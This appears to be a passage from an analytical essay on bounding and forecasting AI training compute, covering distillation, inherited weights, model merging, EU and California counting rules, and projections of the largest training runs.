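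Those percentages apply to a typical Claude model, but the upper bound concerns the largest one. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov observed that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider who used the disclosure as a limit on Anthropic's largest run could be badly wrong.

### A developer that may have concentrated its compute

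None of the companies with published spending put most of its compute into one run. The most likely exception is xAI, which had far fewer chips than OpenAI or Google when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. It trained the model with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If xAI had 280,000 H100-equivalents, the size its Colossus 1 site later reached, for the six months before Grok 4's release, they would have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Grok 4 would account for a third of that total, a share more than five times GPT-4.5's share of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Grok 4's share would be higher if xAI had fewer chips, and lower if part of the training took place before 2025 or the chips worked in 8-bit.

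The estimate for Grok 4 could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Under the same assumptions about the fleet, Grok 4's share could then be anywhere from 11% to almost 100%. xAI may have used a share close to Birch's 80%, or divided its compute much as MiniMax did.

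## Which computation belongs to one model

Comparing Grok 4 with six months of xAI's compute makes sense only if all the computation behind the model took place on xAI's chips in those months. The upper bound depends on the same assumption for every model. That assumption is often false, because developers continue to train old models, learn from other companies' models, or build on models that someone else trained.

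Epoch AI lists a base model for 709 of the 3,731 models in its database (19%). A base model is an existing model that the developer fine-tuned, meaning trained further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data.

### Training that began before the period

Suppose a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model in 2025 and another 10²⁵ FLOP to train it further in 2026. If the developer used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total in 2026, the model's training compute of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is almost twice that year's total. The 2026 total is still an upper bound on the compute of every training run that took place in 2026. To bound the model's full training compute, the analyst needs the developer's total since the model's training began.

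The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. Under these guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its large pretraining run, the initial training on a large amount of data that builds its general abilities. They treat anything the same company does to the model afterwards as part of the same model.

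Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built its reasoning models o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. An outsider who counted OpenAI's compute only for the months when it was training o1 to reason could therefore miss most of the computation that went into the model.

A longer period loosens the bound, but not by much for a fast-growing developer. If yearly compute quadruples, as OpenAI's fleet roughly did in both 2024 and 2025, the previous year adds a quarter to the latest year's total and the year before that adds a sixteenth. All the earlier years together add

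1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

so a bound based on everything the developer has ever computed is only a third higher than one based on the latest year. For a developer whose compute isn't growing, each extra year adds as much as the latest one.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers normally do reinforcement learning on chips that are already counted in their total, so the bound holds as long as the period covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Estimating how much compute the model took is harder. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90 to 99% of all training compute at the time the EU drafted the AI Act, so a count of pretraining alone would have been at most 10% too low. Since then, developers have come to rely much more on reinforcement learning and other methods that such a count omits.

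In reinforcement learning, writing the attempts takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and learning from them takes about 6. If the developer trains on every attempt, writing accounts for a quarter of the compute. If it trains on only one attempt in ten, writing takes 20 FLOP per parameter for each token used in training, so counting only the learning would miss 77% of the compute for this stage.

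### Synthetic data and distillation

The same arithmetic applies to synthetic data. If a developer generates its training text on its own chips, the bound holds as long as the period is long enough. But a developer can also buy the text, or collect it by sending requests to another company's model, in which case the supplier's chips generate it. The developer's total compute is then still an upper bound on its own training run, but not on a count that includes the compute used to generate the data.

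The distinction is harder to draw in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the parent. The new model can pick up abilities that took the parent's developer far more compute to produce. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained 2,000 tokens of Claude's writing, and Claude used a trillion parameters for each token (both figures are guesses), the writing took

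2 × 10¹² × 2,000 × 13 million ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

Training Chinchilla took 11 times as much compute as these exchanges, so adding their compute to MiniMax's total would make little difference. MiniMax's real gain came from Claude's training, which the figure doesn't include.

An analyst could add the parent's training too, but it is hard to know where to stop. The parent's training data may include text that an earlier model wrote, and much of the text on the web now comes from AI. Denain and Wu mention a finding by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. They give the finding little weight because the behavior could come either from deliberate training on Claude's outputs or from web pages in the training data.

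When a model is distilled from another company's model, the bound covers the new model's own training but not the total computation that contributed to its abilities. Counting compute over a longer period doesn't fix this, because the parent model was trained on the other company's chips.

### Downloaded, bought and stolen weights

A company can also get another developer's model directly by copying its parameters, or weights. Unlike a chip's capacity, weights can be copied by anyone who has them, and a copy provides the benefit of all the computation that produced the original.

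Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A company that performs only 10²⁴ FLOP in a year can download them and have a model 38 times larger, in training compute, than it could have trained that year. The bound on the company's largest training run is still correct. The bound on its largest model fails unless the analyst adds the inherited compute:

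compute behind the model ≤ actor's total compute + inherited compute

The same formula applies to bought and stolen weights, but the second term is harder to estimate than it is for published models. Analysts can list published models and estimate the training compute of each, but a sale may be confidential and the victim of a theft may not announce it. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) classes the theft of a leading model's weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, so a theft that hurt nobody would not meet that part of the definition.

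### Merging separately trained models

A developer can also combine several models it trained itself. If all the training ran on its own chips during the period, the bound holds for the combined model, because the separate runs cannot add up to more than the total. But the combined model's training compute can be much larger than that of the largest run. If Alder, the invented developer with four final runs of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, combined the four models, their training compute would add up to 10²⁷ FLOP, which is four times the largest run but only a tenth of Alder's total.

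One way to join models is to put them behind a router, a program that sends each request to whichever model is best at that kind of task. Every model keeps its abilities, but each answer benefits from the training of only one model.

Another way is to average the weights, which produces a single model:

1. Train a base model.
2. Make several copies and train each on different material, such as mathematics, computer code or medical texts. The copies do not communicate.
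3. For each parameter, take the average of its values in all the copies. The result has as many parameters as one copy.
4. Test the merged model, and if necessary train it a little more to repair any damage from the averaging.

If k copies start from the same base, and training changes a given parameter by Δ₁ in one copy, Δ₂ in the next, and so on, its value in the merged model is

base value + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k

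The main drawback is the division by k. Suppose only the mathematics copy, one of four, changes a certain parameter, raising it by 0.4. In the merged model, the parameter rises by only 0.1, so part of what that copy learned may be lost. Changes that all the copies share are kept in full, but then the extra copies have added little. A single long run doesn't have this problem, because each change builds on the ones before it. The developer can multiply the changes by a larger factor before adding them to the base, but changes from different copies may then interfere with one another.

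The copies also need a common starting point. For example, a tiny network might have two internal units, each of which multiplies the input by its own parameter and passes on the result if it is positive. The network adds up what the units pass on. With parameters of 1 and −1, it outputs the absolute value of the input, so 3 and −3 both produce 3. A second network with parameters of −1 and 1 does the same thing, but averaging the two networks' parameters gives 0 and 0, and the resulting network outputs 0 for every input. Large networks that start from different random values can likewise arrange the same abilities in different places, so averaging them tends to destroy what they have learned.

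### What merging loses

The scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much splitting training across copies can hurt performance. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a base model and 5 × 10²⁵ to train each of four copies further, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶. Each copy then results from 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, including the base model's. If the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a single run with all 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have a loss 2.3% lower than one copy's. If the merged model is only as good as one copy, the developer has wasted three-eighths of its compute.

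If the four models had no shared base and each took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a single run using all 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have a loss 6.7% lower than theirs. A merged model could do better than this calculation suggests if it keeps the specialities of several copies, or worse if the averaging does damage.

An analyst can easily count the shared base more than once. Each of the four copies in the first example took 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including the base, and adding these figures gives 10²⁷, but the developer performed only 4 × 10²⁶. The analyst might then conclude that the merged model exceeded the upper bound, or that the developer had chips nobody knew about. Denain and Wu avoid a similar error by counting a base model's training only once when a company releases both the base and a fine-tuned version.

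Averaging is also closely related to data parallelism, in which groups of chips working on one run combine their adjustments after every batch. A developer that averaged the weights of its copies after every batch, instead of once at the end, would be doing the same thing, at least under the simplest training method. It could also average every hundred or thousand batches, so there is no sharp boundary between one run on many chips and many runs that are later merged.

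This creates a problem for any rule that limits the compute of a single training run. A developer could train ten models just below the limit and merge them. The merged model would probably be worse than one trained in a single run with the same total compute, but it could still be better than any model trained in a single run within the limit. A rule that adds up the compute of all the merged models would prevent this.

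A developer that splits its compute across several runs and then merges the results can therefore end up with one model far larger than its largest run, but no larger than its total compute. A model can exceed that total only if someone else did part of the computation.

### Three counting rules

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, states that there is "no agreed-upon standard for measuring" training compute and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, recommend that regulators concentrate on pretraining, although they acknowledge that fine-tuning can add a lot to a model's abilities. Epoch AI, the European Commission and California each use a broader rule.

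Epoch AI counts pretraining and any pretrained base models the developer used as components toward a model's training compute. It is less clear whether fine-tuning counts, because the database's definition of training compute adds it to pretraining, but the notes on estimation put it in a separate column, which has a figure for only 7% of models. Neither page has a rule for synthetic data or distillation.

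For models below 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, the European Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. To decide whether a model has passed that level, it counts cumulative training compute, which generally means all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it could not have picked the best 10 without the rest. It must also count the compute used to train any models whose weights it merged or reused.

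The Commission allows developers to leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may look the same as any other public data
- training the parent model in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
- experiments that help only through what the researchers learn from them
- testing the finished model, and repeating calculations to save memory.

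The upper bound still holds with these exclusions, because they only lower the model's figure. The inclusions can invalidate it, because private synthetic data and reused weights may come from another company.

SB 53 applies to a "frontier model", which it defines as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or merging. The table compares the three rules and uses the Commission's cumulative count.

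| Computation | Epoch AI | European Commission | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, including a reused base model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes, or in a separate column | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | No stated rule | Yes | No stated rule |
| Generating public synthetic data | No stated rule | No | No stated rule |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No stated rule | No | No stated rule |
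| Training models that the developer later merged | Yes, for pretrained components | Yes | No stated rule |

All three rules count raw operations. Epoch AI and the Commission count every operation equally, whatever number format the chips use, and SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations. An analyst who compares these figures with a compute total should therefore count the total in raw operations too, not in 16-bit equivalents.

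### The same model under two rules

Suppose a company called Cedar downloads a dense model with 400 billion parameters, which another developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. That training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual formula. Cedar trains the model on another 5 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and then uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning.

Of the 5 trillion tokens, 3 trillion are private synthetic data that Cedar bought. The supplier generated 30 trillion tokens with a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token, and kept the best tenth. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating them took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The supplier had earlier used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train that model.

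| Computation behind Cedar's model | Amount (10²⁵ FLOP) | Epoch AI's count | European Commission's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the downloaded model | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Further training by Cedar | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning by Cedar | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Generating the synthetic data | 6.0 | – | 6.0 |
| Training the supplier's model | 30.0 | – | – |
| Total | 41.6 | 5.6 | 11.6 |

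The Commission's figure is about twice Epoch AI's. If Epoch AI's researchers treated all of Cedar's work as fine-tuning and put it in the separate column, their main figure would be 3.6 × 10²⁵, and the Commission's would be more than three times as large. Developers can't attribute such differences to measurement error, because the Commission expects their estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

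The choice of rule could also decide whether Cedar's model is a frontier model in California, where the threshold is 10²⁶. The count is 5.6 × 10²⁵ without the synthetic data and 1.16 × 10²⁶ with it. A regulator might argue that generating the data was part of a "material modification", but the definition is unclear on this point.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

Under the European Commission's test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cedar's own training took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 56% of the compute used to train the original model, so Cedar would count as the provider of the new model. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as an exceptional outcome that most fine-tuning will not reach.

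The threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one. A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed amount instead. If the original model is one with systemic risk, as Cedar's presumably is, that amount is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

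SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a model it covered as a new model if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever the size of the original. Cedar's training is above the European threshold but below this one.

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" partly by the computing power that the developer has used, or intends to use, to train a model. Suppose a company acquires a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trains it further with another 2 × 10²⁵. The two amounts together exceed the threshold of 10²⁶, but the company itself has used only a fifth of the threshold. The wording leaves some doubt about whether such a company is a frontier developer.

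### Restating the bound

Suppose that Cedar performed 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, all on its own chips. Its model used 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's count and 1.16 × 10²⁶ by the Commission's. Both figures exceed Cedar's total, which was supposed to be an upper bound, because most of the model's computation took place elsewhere.

A correct statement of the bound has to name the actor, the period, the inherited models and the counting rule. For example, by Epoch AI's count, the total compute for a model that Cedar built in 2026 from the downloaded model is at most 5 × 10²⁵ + 3.6 × 10²⁵ = 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's count also includes the bought data in the inherited part, which raises the limit to 1.46 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both limits are above the corresponding figures for Cedar's model.

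These limits assume that the analyst knows everything Cedar inherited. An analyst who suspects that a company has secretly bought or stolen a model could assume it is the largest known model, GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For Cedar, this would raise the limit to 9.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's count, and Cedar's own chips would account for only 5% of it. A better count of those chips would then be almost useless, and the analyst would need to know how well other developers protect their weights.

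## Forecasting the largest training run from total compute

Some of the chips that developers will use in two years' time don't exist yet, so a forecaster can't count them. One alternative is to project the total amount of AI compute in the world and multiply it by two fractions:

largest run = total AI compute × fraction used to train released models × largest run's share of that training

The equation is true by definition if each fraction is a share of the quantity before it. Suppose all developers together perform 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, use 10% of it to train the models they release, and use a quarter of that training compute for the largest model. The largest run then takes 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A forecast can be wrong only if at least one of its three inputs is wrong, and outsiders know much less about the two fractions than about the total.

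### Projecting the total

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning used this equation to forecast how many models would pass the thresholds governments use in regulation, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, by the end of 2028. Their data came from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which then had compute estimates for more than 450 models. They used the 296 from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024, because many models enter the database some months late and it seemed to lack the smaller ones from that year.

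They had two estimates of how fast total AI compute was growing. The combined training compute of the models in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, and total AI compute would have grown just as fast if training had kept a constant share of it. The other estimate, 3.4-fold, came from a forecast by Romeo Dean for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It combined yearly growth of 1.35-fold in the number of chips, 1.65-fold in the performance of each chip, and 1.5-fold in the share of this capacity in use for AI. Kumar and Manning gave the lower estimate three times as much weight:

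0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

They call this weighting subjective. In their simulation, the growth rate varies around 4.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 90% of draws lie between 3.3 and 4.9.

Dean's forecast is also their main source for the fraction of compute used to train released models. They use 40% for 2025 and 2026, and 30% for 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses. Other estimates are very different. In GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI development, 90% goes to training in 2025 and 70% in the following years, perhaps because GATE counts experiments as training. With GATE's fractions, the median forecast for the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2026 rises from 24 to 34.

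### The largest run's share of training

The last input is the largest run's share of the compute used to train all models that any developer released that year. The table shows this share for five years. The 2023 figure is the compute for Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, divided by Kumar and Manning's total of 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Year | Largest model in the database | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
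| 2018 | ResNet-101 | 78% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 46% |
| 2022 | Minerva 540B | 15% |
| 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 37% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | about 10% |

The largest run's share of total training compute has varied so much that one year's value is a poor guide to the next year's. Applying the 2022 share to the actual 2023 total would have given an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest run, which was really 2.5 times larger. Applying the 2023 share to the actual 2024 total would have given an estimate almost four times too high. GPT-4o, the largest model listed for 2024, took less compute to train than Gemini Ultra had a year earlier, even though the total had grown.

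Kumar and Manning treated 2018 as an outlier. The other shares lay between 10% and 50%, but they extended the range down to 5% because the predicted number of models grows very quickly as the share falls. For their tests on past years, they made every value from 5% to 50% equally likely. For 2025 to 2028, they gave more weight to low shares, with a midpoint of about 16%, because they expected more companies to train models at the largest scale.

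If 40% of all AI compute trains released models, the largest run's share of all AI compute is between

0.4 × 5% = 2% and 0.4 × 50% = 20%

With the 30% they assume for 2027 and 2028, the range is 1.5% to 15%.

Gaps in the database make the historical shares too high, because the denominator omits the compute used to train missing models. For 2023, the database had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models, according to Epoch AI. The size of the error depends on how much compute the other 26 used.

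### Large models take most of the training compute

To get from the largest run to a number of models, Kumar and Manning needed to know how developers spread compute over models of different sizes. They found a regular pattern in every year from 2017 to 2023. If M is the training compute of the year's largest run, the share of compute that went to models of size m or smaller was roughly

(m / M)^k

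with k between about 0.9 and 1.1. When k is 1, models up to a tenth of the size of the largest use a tenth of the compute. The other 90% goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. This figure changes little across the range of k, from 87% at 0.9 to 92% at 1.1.

The next table gives their breakdown for 2023.

| Training compute per model (FLOP) | Compute for all such models (FLOP) | Share of total |
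|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.22 × 10²⁶ | 90% |
| 5 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.16 × 10²⁵ | 8.6% |
| 5 × 10²² to 5 × 10²³ | 1.36 × 10²⁴ | 1.0% |
| 5 × 10²¹ to 5 × 10²² | 1.43 × 10²³ | 0.11% |
| 5 × 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²¹ | 1.51 × 10²² | 0.011% |

Each share is the group's FLOP figure divided by the total. The paper's percentages for the three smallest groups are about 100 times lower, which can't be right given its own FLOP figures.

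Leaving out small models therefore hardly affects the total. If the database omitted half of the compute for every group except the largest, adding it back would raise the 2023 total by only about 10%. Adding a missing model close to the size of Gemini Ultra would raise the total far more.

The pattern also shows why a good forecast of the number of models can hide a bad forecast of the largest run. When k is 1 and the largest run's share of training is s, the number of models above some size x is about

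(1 / s) × ln(M / x)

Suppose developers use 10²⁸ FLOP for training in a year and the largest run takes 20% of it. That run uses 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and about 15 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. If developers instead use half as much compute and the largest run takes 10% of it, that run is a quarter of the size, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP is almost the same, at about 16.

### Tests on past years

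Kumar and Manning checked their method by "predicting" the number of models above 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP in each year from 2020 to 2023. All 12 true values fell within their 90% intervals. For 2023, the median predictions were 54, 22 and 4 models, and the database contained 54, 19 and 4.

The test shows that the method can reproduce past counts, but it is weaker evidence that the method can predict future ones, because the researchers chose the ranges for k and for the largest run's share partly from the same years. The intervals are also wide, such as 36 to 128 for models above 10²³ FLOP in 2023. In four of the 12 cases, both the prediction and the true value were zero. The counts are cumulative, so an accurate prediction for one year makes an accurate prediction for the next more likely. The researchers also note that they often had only six data points for setting a range.

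The test also covers only notable models. This is a small problem for the largest models, most of which meet the criteria because of their cost or performance, but a bigger one for smaller models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and only 156 of them counted as notable.

The same Epoch AI researchers made an alternative forecast and tested it more strictly. They fitted their forecasting model to data up to 2022 and predicted how many new AI models would exceed each of four thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of five models. When they used data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models.

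Their method instead projects the largest run directly from investment in hardware, performance per dollar, and the length of the run, which together give growth of 4.6-fold a year. It then uses the historical distribution of sizes to place the other models below the largest run. In its median scenario, all training compute is five times the compute of the largest run, so the largest run's share is 20%, well inside the range that Kumar and Manning used.

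### Forecasts and counts for 2025 and 2026

Kumar and Manning forecast the following total numbers of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) |

The other forecast is for about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026 and about 30 at the start of 2027, with the 2027 figure ranging from 10 in the conservative scenario to 80 in the aggressive one. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but both extrapolate from the same database, so neither independently confirms the other.

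At the lower threshold, the forecast did well over the period with good counts. Epoch AI's public list, which covers models up to about mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, and interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale gives 32 for mid-2025. However, the researchers who compiled the list could not rule out another 22 models, so the true number may have been as high as 55.

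There are fewer known models above 10²⁶ FLOP than forecast. The list contains only two, xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 followed in July 2025. GPT-4.5 could be on either side of the line. Its listed 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is an estimate based on benchmark scores, while the midpoint assumptions about its hardware imply about 2.3 × 10²⁶. That makes two to four known models at the end of 2025, at the bottom of the forecast interval. GPT-6 Astra raises the number to between three and five in 2026, when the interval starts at 12.

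Some of the shortfall surely comes from missing information, since many of the newest leading models have no compute estimate. But some of it is probably real. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers have put much of their compute into experiments rather than larger runs.

The paper's inputs imply a range for the largest training run, although the paper doesn't forecast one. If total training compute grows 4.1-fold a year from 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, it reaches about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 and 9.3 × 10²⁷ in 2026. If the largest run uses 5% to 50% of each year's total, it would take between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025, and between 4.7 × 10²⁶ and 4.7 × 10²⁷ in 2026. The largest known runs of those years, Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ and GPT-6 Astra at 9.4 × 10²⁶, both fall within these ranges. This is a weak test, though, because each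 range is tenfold, and Astra's run is in the lower half of its range.

### Combining the shares with a count of chips

Applying the range of 2% to 20% to a world total based on chips would be a mistake. If 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training was 40% of all AI compute in 2025, the total was about 5.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is less than the roughly 10²⁸ FLOP that OpenAI alone performed that year.

A rough world total is much higher. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during the year, so the average was about 9.7 million. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, these chips performed

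9.7 million × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 31.5 million ≈ 10²⁹ FLOP

An analyst who assumed the largest training run would use 2% to 20% of the world's total compute would expect it to use between 2 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Grok 4's run used a quarter of the lower figure, or about 0.5% of the world total.

The main error is in the 40%. The equation matches both the chips and the projected training compute only if about 2% of AI compute went to training the kind of released models that the database covers. The largest run's share of all AI compute would then be between 0.1% and 1%. Such a low figure for training is plausible, because many of the world's AI chips are used to recommend posts and advertisements or to serve users, and even OpenAI used only about 7% of its compute budget for final training runs in 2024. Some large models are also missing from the database.

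The mistake has little effect on Kumar and Manning's counts of models, because the counts are based on the training compute in the database, not the number of chips. Their fractions apply to their own total, and an analyst who starts from the number of chips needs a much lower fraction.

### How fast world AI compute is growing

Chip sales now give a more direct measure of growth than was available in April 2025. According to Epoch AI, the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but growth has slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

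If quarterly sales keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate, because older chips make up less and less of the stock. The two rates are already close. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and Epoch AI thinks the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

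These rates are well below the 4.1-fold annual growth in the forecast. Over three years, 4.1-fold annual growth multiplies the total by 69, while 2.6-fold growth multiplies it by 18. With the same fractions, the largest run would be only about a quarter as big at the slower rate. Total use could grow somewhat faster than the number of chips if operators left fewer idle, but only until the chips are fully busy.

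### Why the share cannot keep rising

From 2010 onwards, the training compute of notable models grew about 4.3-fold a year, faster than the 3.3-fold growth of the world's AI compute. The largest run can grow faster than the total only by taking a larger share of it, and that share can't exceed 100%.

If the largest run grows by a factor of g each year and the total by a factor of h, the share is multiplied by g/h each year. A share of s therefore reaches 100% after

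ln(1 / s) / ln(g / h) years

For a starting share of 5%, with g = 4.3 and h = 3.3, that is ln 20 / ln 1.30, or about 11 years. The result depends heavily on the growth rates and the starting share. The table compares a 5% share with 0.5%, which was Grok 4's share of the rough world total for 2025.

| Yearly growth of largest run | Yearly growth of total | Years from 5% to 100% | Years from 0.5% to 100% |
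|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 11 | 20 |
| 5-fold | 3.3-fold | 7 | 13 |
| 5-fold | 2.6-fold | 5 | 8 |
| 1.7-fold | 2.6-fold | Never | Never |

The fivefold rate is Epoch AI's trend for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The last row uses the rate at which the largest known run grew from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra. At that rate the share falls by about a third each year.

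Some forecasts for 2030 depend on the largest training run using a rising share of the world's compute. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that there would be enough chips for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, even after several labs had divided the supply and used part of it to serve users. The uncertainty range was 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the world total grows 2.6-fold a year from 10²⁹ FLOP in 2025, a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 7% of the total in 2030, or 15 times Grok 4's share. With 3.3-fold growth, it would use about 2%.

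The largest training run's share of total compute can't get close to 100%, because some compute is needed to run models. If inference takes half of the world's AI compute, a 5% share growing at the rates in the first row would reach the remaining 50% in under nine years. Competition between developers lowers the limit further. OpenAI, which was probably the largest user, had 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If no developer ever had more than 15%, a 5% share would reach that limit in about four years, and the run would then use all of the developer's compute, leaving none for its other work.

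Run length is another constraint. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018 to longer runs, but runs will stop getting longer once they reach the economic limit of about nine months. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold a year. While runs are still lengthening 1.4-fold a year, the compute used in a run on one site can grow 3.3 × 1.4, or about 4.6-fold a year. After that, it can grow only 3.3-fold a year, unless developers use several sites at once or get more out of each chip.

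### How much room a developer has

A developer whose total compute grows slowly can still keep increasing its largest training run for a while by using a larger fraction of its chips for training. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years.

The researchers expected total compute to grow more slowly because larger investments take longer to carry out. A company can rent a modest number of chips almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. They estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it. Investors also prefer to see the returns on one step before paying for the next, so longer projects delay each decision. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars'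 worth of compute around 2030, but the delays move that date to around 2035.

A short calculation reproduces the limit of one or two years. The researchers estimated from OpenAI's spending that its compute grows 2.2-fold a year. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, its share of that compute would multiply by 5/2.2, or about 2.3, each year. GPT-4.5 took about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Its successors would have needed 14% after one year, 31% after two and 70% after three, which would have left too little for users and experiments.

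OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled each year, faster than the argument assumed, because each dollar bought more computation. Its largest run grew more slowly than the total, and GPT-6 Astra's run will probably account for only about 3% of the company's compute in 2026. OpenAI therefore still has most of its room to increase that share. If total compute triples and the largest run grows fivefold each year, the run's share would take about four and a half years to rise from 3% to 30%.

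A developer can also take a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Suppose they had 20%, and their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled. Their share would grow by a third each year, double in about two and a half years, and reach roughly 80% within five. If Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also grew quickly, this growth in share would have to end sooner.

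Recent spending fits the direction of this argument. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI, compared with 2.6-fold growth in the world's compute capacity. But spending grows faster than compute when prices rise, and the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026.

Once the leading labs can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their total compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require companies to more than double their investment in AI chips and data centres every year, even as computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI expects that investment to approach a trillion dollars a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, so a few more doublings would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Training runs could still get larger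 without those doublings, because even with constant investment the stock of chips would keep growing for years and the chips would keep improving.

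## Why the largest model need not be the most capable

People who estimate the size of an actor's largest training run usually want to know what its best model can do. That takes a second inference:

1. The actor's largest training run took at most C FLOP.
2. The actor's training methods are no more efficient than those of a developer whose models the analyst can test.
3. The actor gets no more out of a model after training than that developer does.

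Therefore the actor's best model is no more capable than the best one that developer could make with C FLOP.

Premise 1 comes from counting chips. Premises 2 and 3 concern know-how, and an actor can make either of them false without adding chips.

### Effective compute

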